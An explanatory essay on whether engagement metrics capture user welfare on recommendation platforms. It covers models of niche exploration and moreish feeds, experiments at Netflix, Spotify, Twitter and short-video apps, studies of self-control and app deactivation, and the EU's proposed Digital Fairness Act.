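utility = Σ δᵗ × (expected utility at visit t)

The discount factor δ is how much the platform cares about the next visit compared with the current one. If δ is 0, only the current visit matters. If δ is 0.99, each visit counts 1% less than the one before, so all the visits together count as much as 100 visits today.

On a single visit, a user shown two popular items has an 84.5% chance of choosing one and a utility of 1.86. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, users who dislike the niche have one good option instead of two. Their chance of choosing something falls to 75.5% and their utility to 1.41.

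Fans are rare, but each one gains a lot, and that gain grows as they become rarer. If fans are a share p of users, their contribution to average utility is roughly p × (1 − p)/p, which approaches 1 as p shrinks. Average utility therefore approaches 2.41, while the chance that a user chooses an item approaches 75.5%. Compared with two popular items, the mixed list produces 10.6% less engagement but 29.3% more utility.

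Engagement doesn't capture the gain because it has an upper limit. The table shows what happens when the first item is popular and the second item's value to the user varies.

| Average worth of the second item | Chance of a choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 75.5% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 84.5% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.02 |
| 99 | Almost 100% | 99.0 |

An item worth 99 gives the user nearly twenty times as much utility as one worth 5, but makes them less than one percentage point more likely to choose something. Two popular items already lead to a choice on 84.5% of visits. Showing a niche item can therefore raise that chance by at most 15.5 points for a fan, however much they love it, and it lowers the chance by 9 points for each user who dislikes it. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, no policy gets more engagement than always showing two popular items.

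### Finding the fans

A platform can stop showing niche items to people who dislike them. Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that starts every user on one item of each type and updates its estimate of whether the user is a fan after each visit. If the estimate falls below its starting value, p, the platform shows that user only popular items from then on.

When fans are very rare and very keen, one visit without a niche choice is enough to rule someone out as a fan, because fans pick the niche item almost every time. Other users pick it on 9% of visits, so they see an average of 1.1 mixed lists.

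At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss of engagement shrinks from 10.6% to 0.12%, because the platform loses engagement to testing only once or twice per user. The utility gain grows from 29.3% to 53.4%, because fans keep their niche items and everyone else goes back to two popular ones. Even at a discount factor of 0.9, the platform loses only 1.2% of engagement, and users' utility still rises by 51.1%. Platforms can also change what they count, but this policy needs only a record of which item each person picked.

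Testing a niche item reduces engagement only slightly because the platform shows two items at once, so a user who dislikes the niche item can take the popular one. Under the same formulas, a user of an app that plays one video at a time would have a 73% chance of accepting a popular item and a 27% chance of accepting a niche item they dislike. Testing would then reduce that visit's engagement by 63% instead of 10.6%.

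### How much depends on extreme tastes

The headline figures describe the limit in which fans are vanishingly rare and value niche items almost without bound. With more ordinary numbers, the formulas give these results for a single visit with a mixed list:

| Share of users who are fans | Worth of a niche item to a fan | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | −10.3% | +28.0% |
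| 10% | 9 | −7.7% | +16.4% |
| 20% | 4 | −5.2% | +4.1% |
| 25% | 3 | −4.6% | −0.7% |

The rule that value grows as fans become rarer matters a great deal. If 1% of users were fans but valued a niche item only five times as much as a popular one, exploring would raise total utility by less than 2%, even with learning and a discount factor of 0.99. It is hard to believe that many people value one type of video 99 times as much as another. Anyone who did would probably search for it by name, but fans in the model get niche items only if the platform recommends them.

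The result also depends on adding up utility across people. In a group of 100 users with one fan, a single mixed list gives the fan about 97 extra units and takes 0.45 from each of the others, or about 45 in total. Total utility rises, but 99 of the 100 users would have preferred the popular list. This objection is much weaker with learning, because each of the 99 then loses about 0.5 units out of 186 over the whole period. That seems a small loss for helping somebody else find what they love.

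Exploring can increase engagement as well as utility, so the two goals conflict less than they first appear to. Fans who get niche items take something on every visit instead of 84.5% of them, and over enough visits this makes up for the engagement lost by testing niche items on everyone else. At a discount factor of 0.99, exploring increases total engagement if more than about 0.6% of users are fans. If 1% are fans, it raises engagement by 0.07% and utility by 52%. A patient company that cares only about engagement should therefore explore too, but it could easily miss such a small increase in a test, and the increase gives almost no indication of how much users benefit.

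Besbes and colleagues checked whether their result holds when the platform knows nothing about the values in advance. They also replaced the two groups of users with a continuous range of tastes, drawn from a family of Pareto distributions. The average value of a niche item stays at zero, but a parameter controls how concentrated the liking is among users. At one setting, 37% of users prefer niche items to the outside option. At a more extreme setting, only 8% do, some of them very strongly.

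This check uses a simpler exploring policy, which shows a mixed list for a fixed number of visits and then only the type the user picked more often. When liking is concentrated enough, this policy gets less engagement than always showing popular items but gives users more utility. With a discount factor of 0.999, the engagement loss is tiny and the utility gain is large. The result doesn't hold for every distribution, and the check compares only two policies, so a more sophisticated engagement-maximising policy might do better for users.

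The model has only one niche, while a real platform may have thousands. Testing fifty niches one after another would take about 55 visits. At a discount factor of 0.99, this would reduce engagement by between 4% and 5% for a user who liked none of them. A platform can shorten the search by using what it knows about similar people, if it has enough data on the niche items.

### Popularity bias at Netflix and Spotify

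Recommendation algorithms learn from records of what people watch or buy, and popular items generate far more of these records. As a result, the algorithms tend to recommend popular items too often, which is called popularity bias. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* models this bias as a fallback, where the system looks for each subscriber's best title but recommends a hit when the evidence for anything else is too weak. Popularity bias can therefore hide a niche film even from people who would certainly watch it if they came across it.

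Better algorithms can reduce the bias because they learn more from the same data. In the Netflix experiment, some subscribers kept the algorithm from before the test, while others received every improvement made over 60 days in early 2025. By a standard measure, the improvements made recommendations 5.7% less concentrated on a few titles and viewing 1.2% less concentrated. Subscribers who received them watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, because there was too little data on these titles and too few people would have liked them best.

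So a company that pursues engagement doesn't necessarily show everyone the same hits. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of viewing choices to data on two million Netflix users. It estimates that ranking titles by popularity would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse. Titles of middling popularity gained the most from being matched with the right people. This is a good reason not to take the always-popular policy as a description of Netflix, though the policy may describe what happens to the most obscure titles.

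Neither study shows how much more users enjoyed what they watched. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about value to users. The 2025 experiment found 0.57% more positive ratings, but it counted a double thumbs-up the same as a single one, so a subscriber who found a new favourite film adds no more to the total than one who found a decent way to spend the evening.

Variety for each person is also a poor way to judge recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Some saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country, while others saw ten that an algorithm had picked from their music listening. The personal picks raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among people who listened to any podcasts, the picks made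 individual listening 11.5% less diverse but listening across the whole group 6.0% more diverse.

The exploring policy in the model would produce a similar pattern once it had found the fans, since they would settle into their niche while other users stuck with popular items. Less variety for one person can therefore result from a better match or from the platform exploring too little, and we can't distinguish the two by counting streams.

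### What happens when platforms explore

Exploration means recommending things that a user may or may not like, partly to learn from the response. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary tests of exploration often find no change in engagement, or a loss. One reason is that the two groups of users being compared are shown videos from the same library. When exploration uncovers a good video, the comparison group soon sees it too, so the test records the losses from exploring but misses much of the benefit.

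To avoid this, Google researchers divided the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform. In one group, they reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had attracted enough positive responses, it no longer qualified for these places and had to compete normally. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that group went on to reach 10,000 further positive responses. The increase was similar for thresholds of 1 million and 10 million, so the platform was finding future hits as well as niche videos through exploration.

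In a separate test, the researchers hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The daily number of users who had a satisfying visit fell, and the effect grew over time. They infer that a larger supply of discoverable videos makes users more satisfied. But hiding videos at random is not quite the reverse of promoting obscure ones, and the satisfaction figures are predictions of how users would answer a survey.

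Su and colleagues also tested a ranking that gives videos with uncertain predictions a chance to score higher than their average prediction. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and people responded positively to videos on 1.25% more topics. This is better evidence for exploration than a rise in watch time alone, but it still counts satisfied people without measuring how satisfied they were.

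Other live tests suggest that variety need not reduce engagement much. *NEXT* (2026) reports that adding a source of less obvious suggestions to a short-video platform with about 100 million users raised watch time by 0.53% and the number of distinct videos shown by 0.51%. On Pinterest, a redesign that showed a better balance of skin tones raised engagement with previously under-represented content by 15% and left overall activity unchanged, according to *Designing Inclusive Platforms* (2025). More diverse recommendations also increased click-through rates on a large news service, according to *Enhancing diversity in news recommendations increases click-through rates* (2026).

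A platform can also choose its experiments more carefully than the model's platform, which tries the same niche on everybody. Li and Tuzhilin (2026) argue in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* that people become curious about something only if they already know a little about it. A viewer may be curious about a caving film after watching several climbing films, but indifferent if they have seen nothing similar. On a large Asian video platform, a recommender that took this into account increased clicks, views and time spent.

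*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* (Hu, Huang and Zhang) analyses a 2022 experiment in which a short-video platform removed half the videos by creators with fewer than 1,000 followers from some viewers' recommendations. Average watch time rose by 0.33%, with an increase among less active viewers and a decrease among the most active, who preferred more diverse content. A platform that looked only at the average would remove the videos. Whether that would be right for viewers depends on how much the most active ones lost, which watch time doesn't measure.

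Counting matches between people has the same problem. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, found that users of a Japanese job site were much more likely to leave if they had few recent matches with employers, while extra matches made little difference to people who already had several. For four weeks in late 2025, the site gave more prominence to candidates who had received fewer than three recent messages from recruiters. The estimated odds that a user would leave fell by about 4%, but the result wasn't statistically significant. A first match is very plausibly worth more than a tenth, but this test was too imprecise to show that acting on this idea keeps people on the site.

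Exploration can also raise engagement in ways that users may not welcome. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it boosted clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. Among viewers who got the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Viewers' responses to the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity videos that the algorithm had underestimated, and the algorithm kept recommending more of them after the campaign ended. Use remained higher for several weeks.

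## Time spent and choices that users regret

The people who watched more celebrity videos after 1 a.m. may have enjoyed it, or may have wished the next morning that they had gone to bed. Their viewing records would look the same either way. The fourth premise in the case for engagement is that people's choices in the moment match what they want on reflection. If that is true, few of those viewers regretted staying up.

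Kleinberg and colleagues examine this premise with a model of a platform whose owner wants only to please its users, like a party host who refills the bowl of potato chips. The company can observe only how long users stay.

### Two selves and one feed

The model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees posts or videos one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens.

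| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value per item | What an item is worth, on average, while the reflective self is still interested |
| q | Span | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more |
| p | Moreishness | The chance that an item draws the user on to the next one without deliberation |
| W | Outside value | What the user could get from doing something else in the time an item takes |

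After each item, the impulsive self acts first. With probability p, it moves on to the next item without the user considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self takes over and stays only if it wants more.

As long as both selves want to continue, it doesn't matter which of them is in control. The conflict begins once the reflective self has had enough, so a session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. The unwanted part begins only if the last wanted item draws the user on, and it continues only while each new item does the same. It lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these items and loses W on each, because they could be doing something else. Adding the two parts together gives

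expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Both formulas apply only if the user visits. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, knowing how hard it will be to stop. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

### How sessions get longer and worse

Suppose an item is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1, and the reflective self has an 80% chance of wanting more after each item. The user then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its feed more moreish and changes nothing else.

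| Moreishness | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 (no visit) | 0 |

The company's tests would show sessions growing from 5 items to 10. If it took one more step in the same direction, the user would quit altogether. The quitting point is

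p = 1 − W / [(v − W)/(1 − q) + W]

which is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6, in this example. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are always longest at the exact point where the user gains nothing from visiting. They suggest that this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

Real users differ, so they wouldn't all quit at once. Suppose a second user gets 5 from each item instead of 2 and is otherwise the same as the first. When moreishness is 5/6, each watches 10 items per visit, for a total of 20. The first user gains nothing and the second gains 15. If the platform raises moreishness to 20/21, the first user leaves and the second watches 25 items and gains nothing. Total viewing rises by a quarter, even though one user has left and the other no longer benefits.

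A platform that moved in small steps might never get that far, because total viewing would halve when the first user left. Companies can at least measure quitting, which is one reason to use retention as a target.

The reflective self's sudden loss of interest is a simplification. Kleinberg and colleagues also try a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, and users behave in much the same way. In both versions, users can predict how much they will get out of a visit. Real people may predict this less accurately, so they could keep visiting a feed that makes them worse off.

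### Identical sessions on two different feeds

A company can't tell from longer sessions whether its content has improved or has only become harder to stop watching. Two invented feeds show why. On both, a wanted item is worth 4 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Span | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wanted items per visit | 5 | 2 |
| Unwanted items per visit | 1 | 4 |
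| Average session length | 6 | 6 |
| Utility per visit | 14 | 2 |

Feed A is worth seven times as much to the user as feed B, but swapping span and moreishness leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. The average session is therefore equally long on both feeds, and one visit in ten ends after a single item on each. A company could not tell the feeds apart from session lengths, however many visits it recorded.

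An item's value affects only whether the user visits. It doesn't appear in the formula for session length, so if every item on feed A became twice as good, the user would be much happier but would stay exactly as long as before.

Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an outsider with good intentions would have the same problem. If a charity wrote a browser plug-in that reordered a user's feed to suit them, but the plug-in could use only their past behaviour, it would also end up favouring whatever kept them watching.

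Besides session lengths, platforms can see what time people watch, what they search for and whether they come back. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a little extra information could help a company separate the two explanations, as long as it interprets the data with a model that allows for internal conflict. A company that assumes people always do what they want would misread the extra data too.

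The errors may also tend to go in one direction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that people's fast, emotional reactions are more consistent than their considered judgements, and therefore easier to predict. A system that learns to raise engagement would then find moreish items sooner than valuable ones. The argument is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure the size of the difference.

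### When longer sessions are good news

Engagement remains a good guide when a platform can improve its content without making it more moreish. Suppose moreishness is zero, and the platform finds items that are worth 2.5 instead of 2 and that raise the span from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions grow from 5 items to 10, as in the earlier example, but this time utility rises from 5 to 15.

A platform often can't change one quality without changing another. A funnier video may be worth more to the reflective self and also be harder to stop at. Using the earlier numbers, suppose an item is worth 2 when moreishness is zero, and its value rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 of moreishness. At a moreishness of 0.5, an item is worth 2.4, sessions last 6 items and utility is 6, up from 5. Up to this point, longer sessions are good for the user. Beyond it, utility falls as sessions keep growing, until the user quits at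 a moreishness of about 0.9 and a session length of nearly 14 items.

So a moreish feed can be better for users than one that isn't moreish at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when value and moreishness rise together in this way, the level of moreishness that is best for the user is always lower than the level that makes sessions longest. The company can't see where that best level is, because the trend in session length doesn't visibly change there.

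Engagement can rise while utility falls even when people have perfect self-control, as Kleinberg and colleagues note. Suppose moreishness is zero, so people watch only what they want to watch, and the platform replaces items worth 3 with items worth 1.5 that people don't tire of so quickly. If the span rises from 0.8 to 0.9, sessions grow from 5 items to 10, but utility falls from 10 to 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues add a bowl of salad to their party example. The host can safely refill it whenever it is empty, because guests who eat a lot of salad probably want more. A sensible host finds out which foods are like salad and which are like chips, and doesn't need to ban chips.

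On this reasoning, the fourth premise is much more likely to hold for hotel bookings than for video feeds, because travellers rarely book a second hotel just because the first booking tempted them to. It may be less likely to hold for browsing. Airbnb found that guests spent a long time looking at homes they had no intention of booking.

### What people do when they can set limits

The model shows that people could use an app more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment that tested whether they do. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed software that recorded how long they used each app on their Android phones. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for well over two hours a day in total.

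Randomly chosen participants got a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people set their limits before they were tempted. In the model's terms, the tool let the reflective self limit a session that the impulsive self would otherwise have prolonged.

Nobody paid these participants to use the tool, but those who had it spent 22 minutes a day less on the six apps than those who didn't, a reduction of 16% over 12 weeks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always use their phones exactly as much as they want, because someone with perfect self-control could stop without a limit.

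Other participants received $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. Over the three weeks of payments, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a fall of 39%. They did not go straight back to their old habits when the payments stopped. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that.

Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model, so a moreish feed wastes some of the user's time today but doesn't affect their use tomorrow. If use today makes use tomorrow more likely, a company has a stronger reason to make its feed more moreish, because it also gains from later visits. Participants in the experiment seemed to pay little attention to how their current use affected their later use, and they somewhat underestimated how much they would use the apps in future.

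Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted their economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions and is about twice the reduction that people achieved with the limits. The limits were an imperfect remedy because they applied only to the phone and people could set them high.

If 31% of the viewing in the two-selves example were unwanted, moreishness would be about 0.69. Sessions would last just over seven items, and utility would be 2.75 instead of 5. The two models define the problem differently, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a user can waste nearly a third of their time on an app and still be better off than without it.

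The participants had all agreed to let researchers track their phones, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when many people were stuck at home, so the exact percentages may not apply to other people or to today's apps. The experiment also treats each app as a whole, so it can't show whether the excess came from ranking, autoplay, messages or boredom.

### Would people be happier without the apps?

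If people use social media too much, they might feel better after giving it up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 35,000 users before the 2020 US election in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They paid some people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with people who deactivated the same app for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the Facebook group improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than its comparison group, and the Instagram group by 0.041 more.

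These improvements are small, which is evidence against the view that the apps make most people miserable. But any improvement is also evidence against a simple reading of engagement, which predicts that people will feel worse when they lose something they use every day. The two-selves model is consistent with either result. A user at a moreishness of 0.8 would lose 1 by giving up the feed completely, but would gain 3 from a version with a moreishness of 0.5. A test of complete abstinence therefore can't show whether people would benefit from a less moreish feed.

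People can also regret using an app for reasons unrelated to self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked US college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students kept their accounts. But they would have paid an average of $28 for everyone, including themselves, to deactivate TikTok, and $10 for everyone to deactivate Instagram.

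A student who feels this way has made a considered choice, not an impulsive one, to avoid being the only one who misses out. They might truthfully say they wish they didn't use TikTok, but setting a time limit would leave them worse off because their friends would still be there. Revealed preference fails here too, for a different reason. The student's choice shows that TikTok is worth having when everyone else has it, and the company can easily mistake this for evidence that students are glad the app exists.

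### What regret can show

The most direct way to find out whether people regret their time on an app is to ask them. If people watch two kinds of video for equally long but say they regret one far more often, their answers give the company information that its viewing records don't contain.

Regret is much less useful for judging whether someone should have visited at all. In the worked example with a moreishness of 0.8, four visits in five end with at least one item the user didn't want. If each wanted item is worth exactly 2, about 36% of visits leave the user worse off than not visiting. A survey could find regret after most visits, even though the average visit is worth 1 to the user. At a moreishness of 0.5, half of all visits end with unwanted viewing, but only about 8% of visits leave the user worse off.

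The wording of a question about regret matters because a user could sensibly answer yes to both "Did you stay longer than you wanted to?" and "Are you glad you opened the app?" The first question is about the end of the session, while the second covers all of it.

People may also report regret because they think they ought to. Somebody who has read a lot about the dangers of phones may feel guilty about an hour of videos that did them no harm, but not about an hour spent on a mediocre novel. People also tend to compare what they did with an ideal alternative. A viewer might think of the run they could have gone for, when they would actually have watched television. In the model, a user who consumes an unwanted item loses W, the value of what they would really have done instead, which may be lower than they imagine.

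The opposite error is also possible. Like the happy hotel guest, a viewer may have no regrets about a feed even though the platform could have shown them a much better one.

Choices people make in advance are better evidence of a self-control problem than regret, especially when those choices have consequences. Someone who sets a limit for tomorrow loses something if the limit is wrong. But people don't always judge better when they plan ahead. On a Sunday night they may underestimate how much they will need a break on Monday, and the reflective self is right in the model only because Kleinberg and colleagues define its preferences as the correct ones. The strongest evidence would be someone setting a limit beforehand, keeping to it and still being glad of it afterwards.

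### The European Union's off switch

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would let people turn off some of the features that keep them watching. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each country had to write into its own law, with a single regulation that applies directly. The directive predates what the Commission calls the "data and attention economy". According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the act would cover social media, video and streaming services, online shops, games and booking sites.

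Article 17, which contains the rules on addictive features, recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI can encourage compulsive or excessive use, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. Companies would mainly have to provide a way to turn these features off. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*, the duty would cover features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use and features that it could reasonably have foreseen would do so. The duty could therefore apply even to a company that meant well, which would matter for a platform like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

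The proposal also changes what counts as a commercial decision by treating continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", a term people might associate only with buying something (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). This makes it easier to apply consumer law to a free video app, which takes users' time rather than their money.

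Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, say that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, the Commission's September proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is in force. The European Parliament and the member states in the Council have yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act and could change it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, and considers this a short time for so many companies to redesign their websites and apps. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border infringements.

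### How much harm would it prevent?

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, cites a lower official figure of €10.3 billion a year in losses from problematic digital practices. An earlier Commission review put the financial harm at €7.9 billion or more, not counting time and well-being (RPC, *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*).

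A law can't prevent more harm than exists, so the €13.7 billion and the €10.3 billion must measure different things. The value of lost time may account for much of the gap. All three figures also cover a wide range of practices, such as subscriptions that are hard to cancel, and none measures the harm from addictive features alone.

That harm would be hard to estimate. In the worked example with a moreishness of 0.8, the user watches nine items and wastes their time on only four of them. Someone who counted the whole session as lost time would get more than twice the true figure, and someone who assumed that people watch only what they want would find no harm. A correct estimate would require knowing where the wanted part of the session ended, which the viewing records don't show.

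### Is an off switch enough?

Many critics think the Commission should have required companies to turn the features off by default. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, told The Brussels Times that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves all the responsibility with users, even though the apps' design undermines their ability to choose. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, called the decision a "historic mistake". The Social Democrats want companies to get users' explicit consent before turning on addictive features.

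The Commission considered this option but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights, rejected it partly because of concerns about disrupting companies' business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's public consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. These respondents already favoured regulation, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, defended the proposal by saying that many consumers want these features. "For adults, we want choice and transparency," she said.

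The two-selves model partly supports both sides. A feature such as autoplay raises moreishness because it starts the next item before the reflective self can intervene. Suppose turning it off lowers moreishness from 0.8 to 0.5. The user in the worked example would gain 3 per visit, and since they understand their own weakness, they would find the switch and use it. Somebody who stays away because their feed has a moreishness of 0.9 would come back with autoplay off, gain 4 per visit and watch six items, so the switch could also win the company some users.

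However, turning the feature off for everyone would make the service worse for some users. When value and moreishness rise together, as in the example of funnier videos, a user can be better off at a moreishness of 0.5 than at zero. These users could turn the feature back on, but only if they knew about it.

Defaults matter because many people never change them, and those who most need to turn autoplay off may be the least likely to look for the setting. Participants in the limits experiment underestimated their future use, and the researchers made sure that those who had the tool knew about it. A company has little reason to draw attention to a button that reduces viewing. If autoplay were off by default, the company would have good reason to promote it, so users who would benefit from turning it on would probably hear about it. This is a good argument for making "off" the default.

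The controls could lead to constant prompts. Domínguez de Olazábal fears they could end up like cookie banners, which companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules. The proposal would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, which should help. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that this ban could also cover useful reminders, such as prompts to check security warnings. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) also argues that existing EU laws already cover much of what the proposal would regulate, and that several authorities would end up policing the same designs. It adds that authorities have yet to enforce those laws consistently, so companies would face new duties before anyone knew how well the old ones worked.

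Other critics reject the whole category of addictive design. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It also asks whether books and television would count as addictive if the test is "excessive" use.

The point about clinical evidence is a fair criticism of the word "addictive", but the case for an off switch doesn't depend on users being addicted. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, and a person can watch four videos too many without having a disorder. The case rests on evidence that people use apps more than they would choose to, which the limits experiment provides. The comparison with books is a stronger objection to a ban than to a switch, because a switch would give viewers a stopping point similar to the end of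 a chapter, where readers can already put a novel down.

ITIF has a stronger case about particular features. The experiment on limits tested whole apps, so it provides no evidence that autoplay or endless scrolling is to blame. In *Social Media Addiction, Behaviourism, and the Limits of the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2025) similarly argues that this EU law puts too much weight on such features and too little on the personal and social causes of compulsive use. Someone who scrolls for hours because they are lonely may just tap the screen more often if autoplay is removed. Researchers could test this by turning off one feature at a time for randomly chosen users. They would need to measure more than viewing time, since people might also watch less because the service had become worse.

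An off switch doesn't help the students who would leave TikTok only if everybody else did, and it still lets the company choose the content. The DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026), which appeared before the proposal, argued that rules aimed at individual decisions aren't enough to deal with addictive design. The features that Domínguez de Olazábal lists mostly affect how a service presents items or encourages people to return. A user who turns off autoplay will still see whatever the ranking puts next. If the company ranks by time spent, it can recover some of the lost viewing by choosing videos that are harder to stop watching.

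## Asking users what they want to see

A platform could ask users what they want to see and rank posts by their answers, called stated preferences, instead of guessing from how long they stay. If people's choices in the moment matched what they want on reflection, the two methods would produce much the same feed. Researchers can test this by asking people about the posts that an engagement ranking picks for them.

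### An audit of Twitter's feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ran such a test on Twitter before it became X, and reported it in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. They pre-registered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

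Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and hid the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from the accounts each person followed. This chronological feed reflects people's decisions about whom to follow but doesn't depend on predictions of what they will engage with. On average, between two and three of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

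Participants then judged all the posts, mixed together in random order. For each post, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether the post was political. They also answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" to whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. Participants completed 1,730 surveys in total, and some took part up to four times.

The table shows how the algorithm's posts differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's average scores varied in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

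| Outcome | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | +0.31 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.38 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | No clear difference |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 | – |
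| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Reader wants posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm showed users angrier and more partisan posts, and they didn't prefer the political posts it selected. They liked its selection as a whole only slightly more than the chronological one. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. This is evidence, at least for political posts, against the premise that people's choices in the moment match what they want on reflection.

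The differences look less dramatic in the original units. About 11.6% of the algorithm's posts expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 8.5% of the chronological ones. Some of that increase may come from the algorithm showing more political posts, because the researchers counted every non-political post as free of hostility. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political posts scored 0.47 when the algorithm chose them and 0.52 in the chronological feed. Users still answered "yes" more often than "no" when asked if they wanted to see the algorithm's political posts.

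The audit captured each feed at one moment, so it can't show whether these posts changed anyone's views for long. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that it has shown them.

### Ranking by the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed for each participant. They took the roughly twenty posts the person had judged, put the "yes" posts first and the "no" posts last, and kept the top ten. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory.

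The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile. But almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. The fall in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could therefore show people more of what they already agree with.

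There may have been few civil posts from the other side to promote, because the pool held only about twenty posts, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm. A platform has many more posts to choose from.

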